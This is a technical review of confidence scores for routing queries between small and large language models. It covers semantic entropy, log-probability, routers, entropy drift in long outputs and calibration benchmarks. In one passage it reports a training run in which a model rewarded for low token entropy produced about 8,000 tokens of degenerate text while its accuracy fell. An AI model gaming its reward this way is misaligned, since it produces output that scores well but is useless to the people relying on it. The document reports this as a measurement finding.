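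The difficulty row is a control. On the synthetic problems, difficulty is the number of digits times the number of operations, which a simple program can compute from the question. It predicts mistakes as well as semantic entropy does, so sampling ten answers didn't improve the prediction. Pishehvar and colleagues had accepted the 0.83 as a positive result until they ran this comparison. On GSM8K, they measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a live system wouldn't have, and semantic entropy was still a much better predictor than difficulty. Average log-probability only matched difficulty at predicting mistakes, though it was better at predicting fixes.

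Log-probability scored 0.43 on synthetic arithmetic, which is below chance, so wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than right ones. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that this comes from the mean's length bias, because harder problems lead to longer working.

Accuracy figures need a baseline too, because calling a better model more often raises accuracy even if the choice of queries is random. If the small model is right on a share $a_S$ of queries and the large model on a share $a_L$, escalating a random share $\rho$ gives an expected accuracy of

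$$(1-\rho)\,a_S + \rho\,a_L.$$

On GSM8K, the small model answered 37.2% of questions correctly and the large model 48.4%, so sending a random 56% of questions to the large model gives 43.5% accuracy. Sending the same number chosen by semantic entropy gave 52.8%. This was higher than the large model's own accuracy because only the small model was right on 8.8% of the questions. On the synthetic problems that share was 2.1%, so choosing questions by any score could have improved on the large model's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

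AUROC estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. In a pilot with 15 synthetic arithmetic questions, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.857 for predicting mistakes, about twice its later value on 96 questions. Even with 250 questions, the 95% interval around the GSM8K AUROC of 0.647 ran from 0.577 to 0.711. Repeating the sampling on the same 96 questions moved semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.037, so a difference of that size between two measures is weak evidence that one is better.

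Grading errors can also ruin a test without causing a crash. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the software searched only the last sentence of each response for the right answer, which was often in an earlier one. This made both models look weak. Searching the whole response raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's from 4% to 12%.

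### Log-probability against trained routers

Many routers learn from labelled queries which ones a small model can handle. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether this training is worthwhile by comparing one such router with the small model's average token log-probability, a confidence score that needs no training. The router was a logistic regression that used an *embedding* of the query (a list of numbers representing its meaning) to predict whether the small model would answer correctly. The small models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

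Nguyen trained a router for each model on 1,000 labelled questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Nguyen then tested the routers on about 950 other MMLU-Pro questions per model and 500 questions from TriviaQA, which requires short written answers and was not in the routers' training data.

| Small model | MMLU-Pro: log-probability | MMLU-Pro: router | TriviaQA: log-probability | TriviaQA: router |
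|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.717 to 0.833 for log-probability on TriviaQA, with the top of the range slightly above the highest figure for any single model. On MMLU-Pro, log-probability was significantly better than the router for Qwen and tied with it for the other two models. On TriviaQA, the router fell almost to chance because it had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were easy, which was little help with a different kind of question. The log-probability comes from the answer the model has just written, so a change of topic doesn't make it unreliable in the same way.

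This is good evidence against training a router on one exam and using it on another. It is weaker evidence against routers in general, because Nguyen tested a simplified version of RouteLLM, and a router trained on mixed traffic might have performed better. Nguyen also didn't test a rule trained on token probabilities, like the one that worked well for Gupta and colleagues. The absolute figures are uncertain by about 0.05, since two AI graders disagreed on 13% of 100 sampled answers.

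Nguyen got worse results from asking each model whether it could answer the question correctly and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The AUROC on MMLU-Pro was between 0.562 and 0.638, even with relevant reference material added to some prompts. But asking takes less than a second, while writing an answer and averaging its log-probabilities takes 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, so it might serve as a first filter.

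Nguyen also simulated a cascade on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the large model. The accuracies below are averages over the three small models, and the random column comes from the formula above.

| Escalation rate | Accuracy using log-probability | Accuracy at random | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 0 |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 |
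| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from calling Claude more often, and fairly little comes from choosing which questions to send it. The small models got 64% of the questions wrong, so even questions chosen at random include many that need correcting. Token confidence, with an AUROC of about 0.68, is useful when it takes no extra computation, but it doesn't make a weak small model a good first stage.

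Savings can be larger when the small model is better suited to the task. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) matched the accuracy of its largest model at 20–40% lower cost on MMLU, the older and easier version of the exam. The method combines an estimate of whether a model knows the answer with the probability that the model's response is right.

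### Near-zero entropy in very small models

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, was much more pessimistic about token probabilities. The study tested four small models, with between 360 million and about 1 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 tests and was as low for wrong answers as for right ones, so Mudgal called token entropy "blind" in models of this size. The 35 tests cover seven pairings of a small model with a larger one. Some pairings share the same small model, so there are only 20 distinct combinations of small model and benchmark. Each test used 20 to 50 questions.

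Nguyen used log-probability and Mudgal used entropy, but this difference can't explain why their results conflict. If a distribution has almost no entropy, one token has almost all the probability, so its log-probability is also close to 0.

Model size explains some of it. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 uncertainty measures on several models, and their AUROC figures for direct answers to TriviaQA questions include these:

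| Small model | Mean token entropy | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Perplexity ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of average log-probability. Both token measures separate right answers from wrong ones less well in the smaller models, but still do better than chance. Mudgal tested Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, among other models. In tests by Pishehvar and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B's average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.647 on GSM8K.

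The task and the length of the answer probably matter too. Mudgal says the models wrote very short responses, such as "A" or "Yes", while a TriviaQA answer is usually a name the model has to recall. A post-trained model can give one letter almost all the probability even when it is guessing. Nguyen's MMLU-Pro questions were also multiple choice, but the models took seconds to answer them, which suggests they wrote more than a letter.

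The study may also have a measurement problem. In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B answers "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples give D, A, B, D and C. According to Mudgal, every token in such responses has a probability above 0.999. Even with five-token responses, a sample would then differ from the most likely response less than 0.5% of the time, and three or more of five samples would differ about once in a million tries. The entropy and the samples therefore can't reflect the same distribution. They may come from different outputs. The sampling method used about 640 tokens per query, which equals five samples that each reach the study's 128-token limit.

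The accuracy figures are also odd. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would get about half of them right, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5–8% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 0%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the software failed to read many of the answers. In a separate multiple-choice study, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B followed the required answer format only 27.7% of the time, while ten other models did so more than 96% of the time. If many of the answers marked wrong are formatting failures, low entropy on them is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answer.

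Entropy can still separate right answers from wrong ones when its average rounds to zero. If every right answer had an entropy of 0.0001 and every wrong one 0.0004, both averages would appear as 0.000, but the AUROC would be 1. Mudgal's result is a good reason to check the spread of scores before choosing a very small model that answers with a single letter, but it doesn't show that token probabilities fail in small models generally.

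### Agreement among several answers

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that uncertainty over wording raises mean token entropy. Agreement in meaning has an advantage over token probabilities because it is not affected by this uncertainty.

The disadvantage is cost, because the small model has to write several answers to every query, even those it doesn't pass to the large model. Suppose the small model writes $k$ answers per query at 1 unit each, the large model costs $\gamma$ units per query, and a fraction $\rho$ of queries goes to the large model. The cascade saves money only if $\gamma > k/(1-\rho)$.

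If the small model generates ten samples per query and 56% of queries go on to the large model, the cascade saves money only when an answer from the large model costs more than about 23 times as much as one from the small model. With a single sample and the same escalation rate, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times. In the GSM8K test, the large model had 12 times as many parameters as the small one. If cost is proportional to size, the cascade cost as much per query as 16.7 small-model answers, compared with 12 for the large model alone.

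Using fewer samples can solve this. When Pishehvar and colleagues repeated the test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.862 with ten samples, 0.865 with five and 0.791 with three. The five-sample cascade used 11.6 units and was right 52.0% of the time, while the large model used 12 units and was right 48.4% of the time. Combining five samples with the average log-probability used 9.8 units and was right 50.8% of the time. These totals leave out the separate model that compares the answers' meanings.

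Sampling several answers also improves the small model's final answer, because the cascade can return the most common one. The small model's accuracy rose from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten, so some of the benefit of sampling does not come from choosing which queries to escalate.

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) measures agreement among different small models on open-ended tasks such as translation and summarisation. Each model writes one answer, and the cascade returns the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. If even that average is too low, the cascade calls the large model, Llama 3.1 70B. The next table compares this method with the best cascade using token probabilities, with each limited to 40% of the large model's computation.

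| Task (measure of quality) | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD reading comprehension (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEURT) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement did better on three of the four tasks, but only narrowly on summaries and translation. It did worse on TriviaQA, where answers are one to three tokens long and most of the small models perform poorly. Soiffer and colleagues explain that weak models disagree so often on such questions that their disagreement carries little information. The comparison also uses whichever combination of models scored best on the test for each method, so a developer choosing in advance might do less well.

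Part of the gain from using agreement between models comes from picking the best of several answers. To measure the value of agreement alone, the researchers paired Qwen2.5-1.5B with the weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B and never returned the weaker model's answer. On German-to-French translation, average quality over all escalation rates was 0.6130 with random escalation, 0.6263 with the best token-probability score and 0.6307 with agreement. Running a very small second model therefore gave a gain over random escalation about a third larger than the best token-probability score did.

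Agreement can also be faster than token probabilities. On SQuAD, reaching 98% of the large model's quality took 163 milliseconds per question with agreement and 221 with token probabilities, compared with 410 for the large model. These times assume that the small models run in parallel on separate hardware, so a developer with one graphics card would lose much of the advantage.

Checking whether samples agree can't reveal a mistake that every sample repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Mudgal found that Gemma 3 1B gave consistent but wrong answers, so the cascade rarely escalated them. Token probabilities are often misleading too when a model is confidently wrong.

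### Confidence in the first tokens

For short factual answers, the first token contains much of the information needed to judge the answer, because it often begins the name that answers the question. If the first few tokens were enough, a cascade could get its score with very little computation and perhaps call the stronger model before the small model had finished.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested how well token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They skipped openings such as "Answer:" and computed the entropy $H$ over the 100 most likely candidates for the first token of the answer itself. Their score is $1 - H/\log 100$, which is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely.

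The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning with ten sampled answers and 0.700 for the model's stated confidence. It needs about one-eleventh as much generation as the sampling method. It was significantly better than sampling in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the differences in the other three could be due to chance. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so they seem to measure much the same thing.

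Gabriel and Wang didn't compare the first token with the average over the whole answer. Nguyen's study allows a rough comparison, since it used similar versions of the same three models on TriviaQA:

| Model | First-token score | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.717 |

The questions and graders differed, so small gaps mean little, but the results show no sign that ignoring the later tokens helps. The first-token score is also harder to get from a hosted model, because it uses 100 candidate tokens and services that return alternatives often return at most 20. The software also has to find where the answer begins.

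Token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well when the answers are longer. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini argued for and against the merits of student essays, and GPT-5-mini graded each argument for following instructions, justifying its claims and using evidence from the essay. The paper compares these grades with many statistics of the token log-probabilities, taken over the first 3, 5 or 10 tokens, the last half, or the whole response.

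For each grade, the best statistic had a rank correlation with the grade of between 0.09 and 0.39, where 1 means the same order. Severe failures, such as invented evidence, were easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.85 for supportive arguments on the two sets of essays and about 0.63 for critical ones. According to the abstract, early tokens were consistently the best predictors, but in the detailed results for supportive arguments on one set of essays, the median log-probability of the whole response was best on every grade except the detection of severe failures.

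The most useful early statistic was usually the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities among the first three tokens. Responses differed most in confidence at the start, which may be why the early tokens were informative. But the researchers report only the best few of the many statistics they tried, so the same statistics would probably do worse on new essays. The grades also varied little. GPT-5-mini gave 93% of the arguments full marks for evidence.

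## Why confidence drifts as a model continues its own text

When a model starts an answer, its prefix contains only the query and any instructions. By the thousandth token, most of the prefix may be text the model wrote. This can change the token probabilities even if the task gets no harder or easier. Dividing a confidence score by length doesn't remove this drift, which is separate from the length bias caused by how the score combines the probabilities.

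### Human prefixes and generated prefixes

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the human text before it. Even if it predicted the previous token badly, the prefix contains the actual token from the text rather than the model's prediction.

During generation, the model's own unlikely tokens become part of the text it continues. In the earlier example, sampling picks "Perth" as the capital of Australia 5% of the time. Few documents contain that sentence, so the model was rarely trained to continue it. It might describe Perth, correct itself or start a list of common mistakes. If it divides its probability among all of these, its entropy rises, and sampling becomes more likely to pick another odd token. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation *exposure bias*, and the result is *error accumulation*.

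Odd tokens can matter even when they are rare. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being odd enough to cause trouble, 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token.

A longer prefix also gives the model more information, which lowers entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as models process more of a human-written text, some of the next tokens become almost perfectly predictable. Whether confidence rises or falls during an answer depends on which effect is stronger.

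### Entropy calibration

To tell whether a model is too unsure of its own text, researchers need something to compare its entropy with. They use *log loss*, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to human text. Let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $p^*$ the distribution of human responses. The model is entropy calibrated if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \hat p(\cdot|x)}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y|x)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy on its own text}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*(\cdot|x)}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y|x)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}.$$

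Both sides of the comparison use the model's probabilities and differ only in who wrote the text. Researchers can also compare them at each step $t$ to see whether a gap opens as the text gets longer.

Entropy calibration concerns a model's distribution over text and doesn't measure whether its answers are correct. In the Australian example, the model gives Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 1.03. If human writers name the four cities with the same frequencies, the log loss is also 1.03, so the model is perfectly entropy calibrated even though it names the wrong capital 40% of the time. If the writers always name Canberra, the log loss is 0.51 and the model has too much entropy. If they name Sydney half the time, Canberra 30% of the time and the other two 10% each, the log loss is 1.38 and the model has too little entropy,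 even though it is right twice as often as the writers.

The definition also averages over prompts, so too much entropy on one prompt can cancel too little on another. A model could satisfy the definition and still give poor confidence scores on every query.

### How large the gap could be in theory

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, asked how far entropy could depart from log loss in a model that predicts human text well. They measured the model's error by $\varepsilon$, the amount by which its log loss per token exceeds the lowest possible value. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, restate the result in a short form, in which the gap at step $t$ can be as large as

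$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.01 + √10, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, which means it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. Adding 3.2 nats would raise that to more than 560 words. The bound therefore allows a model that predicts one token almost perfectly to become nearly incoherent within a page or two.

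The original version is looser still. It covers the average over a whole sequence of $T$ tokens and includes the logarithm of the vocabulary size $M$:

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

With the same $\varepsilon$, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 48 nats. Entropy over a vocabulary of that size can't exceed 10.8 nats, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

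Braverman and colleagues also describe a model that shows why the guarantee cannot be made much tighter. At each step, the model has a probability of $1/T$ of switching permanently to random words, and otherwise it imitates human text perfectly. For $T = 1{,}000$, the chance of switching adds only about 0.001 nats of log loss per token, but 63% of outputs have turned to nonsense by the thousandth token. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the model's average entropy at that point is about 8, a rise of 5 nats. The short formula gives a rise of only 1 nat for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ because it leaves out the vocabulary factor, so it is a guide to how the possible gap grows with length, not a strict limit.

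Real models had smaller gaps. In the four models Braverman and colleagues tested, entropy on generated text was 0.2 to 0.95 nats higher than log loss on human text. GPT-2 had the largest gap, with its perplexity rising from 23.7 to 61.2.

### Base models from 2023 and 2024

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written Wikipedia article, story or programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples from each of the three datasets and sampled the continuations from each model's unmodified distribution.

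Log loss on the human text stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while entropy on the generated text rose. The gap between them widened as the models wrote more.

Larger models did little better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap as a power of model size. The *scaling exponent* was about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. By those figures, a model ten times as large has a gap about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. A developer who moves from a 1-billion-parameter base model to a 10-billion-parameter one can therefore expect better answers but nearly the same drift in prose.

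To explain the difference between prose and code, the researchers built a simple model of derailment. It learns by counting $m$ training tokens, drawn from a vocabulary in which the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It then generates normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. From then on, its entropy is higher by a constant $C$. If each step has a probability $q$ of producing such a token, the average entropy at step $t$ is

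$$H_t = H_0 + \bigl(1-(1-q)^t\bigr)C \approx H_0 + qtC.$$

If $q$ is 0.0002 and $C$ is 5 nats, the average rises by 0.1 nats after 100 tokens and 0.9 after 1,000. After 1,000 tokens, 82% of the outputs are still unaffected and the other 18% are 5 nats higher. If real drift works this way, it lowers confidence a lot in a few bad answers rather than a little in every long one, and a cascade should escalate those bad answers.

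More training data reduces $q$ in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, a thousand times as much data cuts $q$ by a factor of ten. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, more data hardly helps, because a larger training set keeps bringing in new tokens that appear only once. Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with the fitted ones:

| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
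|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction roughly matches the difference between prose and code, but Cao and colleagues say that confirming the relationship would take more than three datasets. A real model also doesn't derail whenever it writes a rare word, and they suggest that rare ideas and phrases play the same part in it as rare tokens do in the simple model.

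### Sampling settings can reverse the drift

Many systems use greedy decoding, a temperature below 1 or truncated sampling, all of which make unlikely tokens rarer or remove them. Confidence can then rise as the answer gets longer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, showed this in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Its entropy fell during generation at low temperatures, rose at high ones and stayed roughly flat at 1. They suggest the model tracks how surprising each incoming token is and becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising ones. The flat result at 1 seems to conflict with the rise Cao and colleagues found, but it comes from only 20 continuations, and a sample that small could easily miss a rare derailment.

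Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the *branching factor* in *LLM Probability Concentration*. This is the exponential of the average entropy, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In both base and post-trained models, it usually fell as the output got longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the decline doesn't require meaningful text. Yang and colleagues used truncated sampling with a top-P of 0.9 and computed entropy after removing the unlikely tokens, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cao and colleagues.

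To test the effect of odd tokens directly, they also replaced the start of the prefix with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, as exposure bias would predict, then fell again as the model added its own text. In the rare-token model a derailed output never recovers, but real models can recover, at least with truncated sampling.

### Post-training and low entropy

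Post-training usually lowers entropy. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced entropy on generated text and raised log loss on human text, much as lowering the temperature does. In the largest models, entropy fell below log loss, so by this measure they were too certain of their own text. Llama 3 was an exception. Instruction tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, and the researchers suspect a problem with the tokeniser settings.

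Yang and colleagues found that post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A post-trained model's uncertainty may therefore start too low to fall much further as it writes.

Part of the reduction in entropy depends on whether the model is continuing its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave each post-trained model its own answers and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Models with about 70 billion parameters had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers. At about 2 billion parameters, the difference was close to zero. The small model in a cascade may therefore be too small to show this effect, although post-training can still make it overconfident in other ways.

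Low entropy isn't evidence of good text. In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, Cao and colleagues found that outputs with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data. One, with an entropy of 0.068 nats per token, reproduced an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Outputs with about 2.5 nats per token read well, and those with 5 or more were incoherent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in training that used token-level entropy as the reward. In the worst run, outputs grew to about 8,174 tokens of degenerate text with an entropy of about 0.007, and accuracy on programming problems fell from a peak of 15.8% to 8.3%. A cascade that accepted outputs with high average token probability would have accepted almost all of that text.

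There is also evidence that post-trained models do not always look more certain in longer answers. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks. They generated 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task, choosing each token from the 100 most likely, and correlated each output's length with its entropy per token. In base models, longer outputs usually had lower entropy per token. Instruction tuning raised the correlation in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. For programming, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61 in Qwen3-8B, from −0.38 to 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B and from −0.27 to 0.40 in Gemma 3 12B.

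The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues followed entropy from one position to the next within outputs, while Cheng and colleagues compared whole outputs of different lengths. A model can grow more certain as it writes and still produce its longest programs when it is least sure how to solve the problem. A score averaged over the answer reflects both patterns, so a developer needs to check for each.

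### A small model falling behind a large one

Speculative decoding provides a different kind of evidence, because a small draft model and a large target model predict the same tokens after the same prefix. *Test-Time Speculation* (Kumar, Sanghavi and Das, 2026) tracked Llama 3.1 8B as the target and EAGLE-3 as the draft over long outputs. The target's entropy fell as the output grew longer, while the draft's loss on the target's most likely token rose from 2.8 to 6.4 nats. This means the probability the draft gave that token fell from about 6% at first to about 0.17% by 12,000 tokens.

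This made the draft much less useful. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the average number of tokens EAGLE-3 produced per drafting round fell to about 1.1 after roughly 20,000 tokens, which gives almost no speed-up.

Errors accumulating in the draft's own text can't be the main cause, because the target rejects bad tokens before they become a lasting part of the prefix. Kumar and colleagues blame the draft's training, which used sequences of at most about 2,000 tokens. Their remedy, which supports this explanation, was to keep training the draft on the target's predictions during generation. This increased the number of accepted tokens by 41% on average for another draft model, DFlash.

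The result may not carry over directly to cascades. EAGLE-3 is a small add-on that uses the target's internal states, while the small model in a cascade is usually a complete language model, often trained on much longer texts. The rising loss also measures the draft's disagreement with the target, not its uncertainty. A draft that gives the target's choice a probability of 1 in 600 could be spreading the rest widely or putting nearly all of it on a different token. In the second case, its confidence score would stay high while its predictions got worse.

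### Mistakes can accumulate without lowering confidence

Entropy calibration leaves open whether the content of a long answer gets worse. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, addresses this with a theoretical model of errors that build on one another. Suppose every token has at least a probability $\delta$ of making the answer unacceptable by itself. The chance that an answer of $L$ tokens is acceptable is then at most

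$$\gamma(L)\,e^{-\delta L},$$

where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and shrinks when earlier errors make later ones more likely. For $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 37% even if the errors don't affect one another.

How fast $\gamma(L)$ shrinks depends on which tokens depend on which others. Majumdar argues that most dependencies in code are between nearby tokens, so a mistake's effects tend to stay local. In a poem, an early mistake can affect everything after it, and $\gamma(L)$ falls exponentially with length. The proofs support this contrast less strongly than the discussion does, because for code-like text they show only that $\gamma(L)$ falls no faster than some exponential, which doesn't rule out a rapid decline.

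The theory also assumes that later tokens never bring an answer closer to the correct one. A model that corrects a mistake in its working breaks that assumption, so the limit may be too pessimistic for models that check their own reasoning. Majumdar does show that outside checks help if they find and replace errors during generation.

Under this theory, accuracy can fall without token probabilities falling too. After a wrong step in a calculation, a model can carry out every later step correctly and with high confidence. The mistake may then lower the probability of only one token, or of none.

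### Which way drift moves an escalation score

None of these studies measured drift in a cascade, so the effects on escalation below are inferences from how entropy and log-probability behave. The inferences assume a score that averages token log-probabilities over the whole answer.

| Small model | Likely change in later tokens | Likely effect on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unmodified sampling | Less certain | Lower scores, so more escalation |
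| Base model, low temperature or truncated sampling | More certain | Higher scores, so more accepted errors |
| Post-trained model, usual sampling settings | Often more certain | Higher scores, unless the model writes longer answers when it is unsure |
| Draft model beyond its training length | Less agreement with the large model | Unknown, because disagreement doesn't reveal the draft's own confidence |

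Even a small drift can change whether the cascade escalates. Suppose a post-trained model's log-probabilities average −0.40 over the first 200 tokens and −0.30 over the next 800. A 200-token answer then has a geometric mean probability of 0.67, and a 1,000-token answer has 0.73. With a threshold of 0.70, the cascade escalates the short answer and returns the long one, even if both are equally likely to be right. If a base model averages −0.30 over the first 200 tokens and −0.40 over the next 800, the short answer scores 0.74 and the long one 0.68, so the cascade escalates the long answer instead.

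Most cascades use a post-trained small model with fairly cautious sampling, so the greater risk is probably that long wrong answers score too high. This is less certain for models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, because most of the evidence comes from models of 8 billion or more. A developer can check which way confidence drifts by plotting average log-probability against position for the small model's own answers, using the same sampling settings as the live system. The plot should use the same set of long answers at every position. Otherwise, short answers drop out and the average can change simply because different queries remain.

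The plot shows how confidence changes, but not whether the change is justified. A lower score may be justified, as with the long translations that Gupta and colleagues studied, and finding out requires grading answers of different lengths.

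## Calibration measured along long answers

To tell whether a change in confidence is justified, researchers need to know which parts of a long answer are right. This is hard with ordinary text, because two good biographies of the same person can use different words and include different facts. Researchers usually have another model split the text into claims and check each one, but that model also makes mistakes.

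Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv avoided this problem in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (ICML 2026) with a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), in which every prompt has exactly one correct output. They used it to test more than 50 models, including versions of Qwen3, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### How SALT works

The main results cover six tasks, and software computes the correct answer to every prompt.

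| Task | What the model has to write | Prompts | Average items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of each base in a sequence (A pairs with T, C with G) | 300 | 97 |
| Kronecker product | Every product of an entry in one matrix and an entry in another | 300 | 29 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from some formulas, with that value | 400 | 21 |
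| Words collection | Every word of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 300 | 20 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 13 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product of two matrices | 300 | 3 |

Only the DNA answers average close to 100 items, so the results are more informative about lists and tables than about documents of several thousand words.

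Amit and colleagues grade each answer in units of two sizes. An *atom* is the smallest part that means something by itself, such as one entry in a matrix. If an entry should be 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong. A *line* is a larger group, such as a row of the matrix. A unit's confidence score comes from the probabilities of its tokens. The scores leave out any reasoning the model wrote before its final answer.

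Exact grading matters because wrong labels make a good confidence score look worse than it is. Suppose half the units are right, and the grader mislabels a random share $\varepsilon$ of them. If the true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is about

$$A - \varepsilon(2A - 1).$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfect score would measure 0.90 and a chance-level score would still measure 0.50, so noisy grading shrinks the differences between scores.

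Real graders can be noisier than that. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compared automatic fact-checkers with human annotators on 786 claims from biographies. A widely used method, FActScore, agreed with the annotators 70% of the time, and the paper's own method, BAFE, 89%. If all the disagreements were random grading errors, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as about 0.66 with FActScore and 0.81 with BAFE. Errors that depend on length would be more misleading. For example, a grader that wrongly rejects long answers makes any score that falls with length look better than it is.

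SALT has a different weakness, which comes from matching items by position. If the correct list is "red blue green red" and the model leaves out "blue", its second and third words count as wrong because "green" and "red" are each one place too early. One omission can therefore make most of the items after it count as wrong. When Amit and colleagues realigned the lists to allow for gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially in the logic task. They kept strict matching for the main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. This is reasonable, but it means accuracy can fall along an answer even if the model is as good at finding the last item as the first.

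### Calibration from the start of an answer to the end

Amit and colleagues grouped atoms by their relative position in the answer and computed ECE for each group. With the uncorrected mean token probability as the confidence score, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end.

ECE can rise along an answer even if token probabilities don't. If the mean probability stays at 0.95 while accuracy falls from 75% to 45%, ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Accuracy did fall along the answers in SALT, so at least some of the increase in ECE probably comes from confidence not falling with it. This effect is separate from entropy drift, which can occur even when accuracy stays the same.

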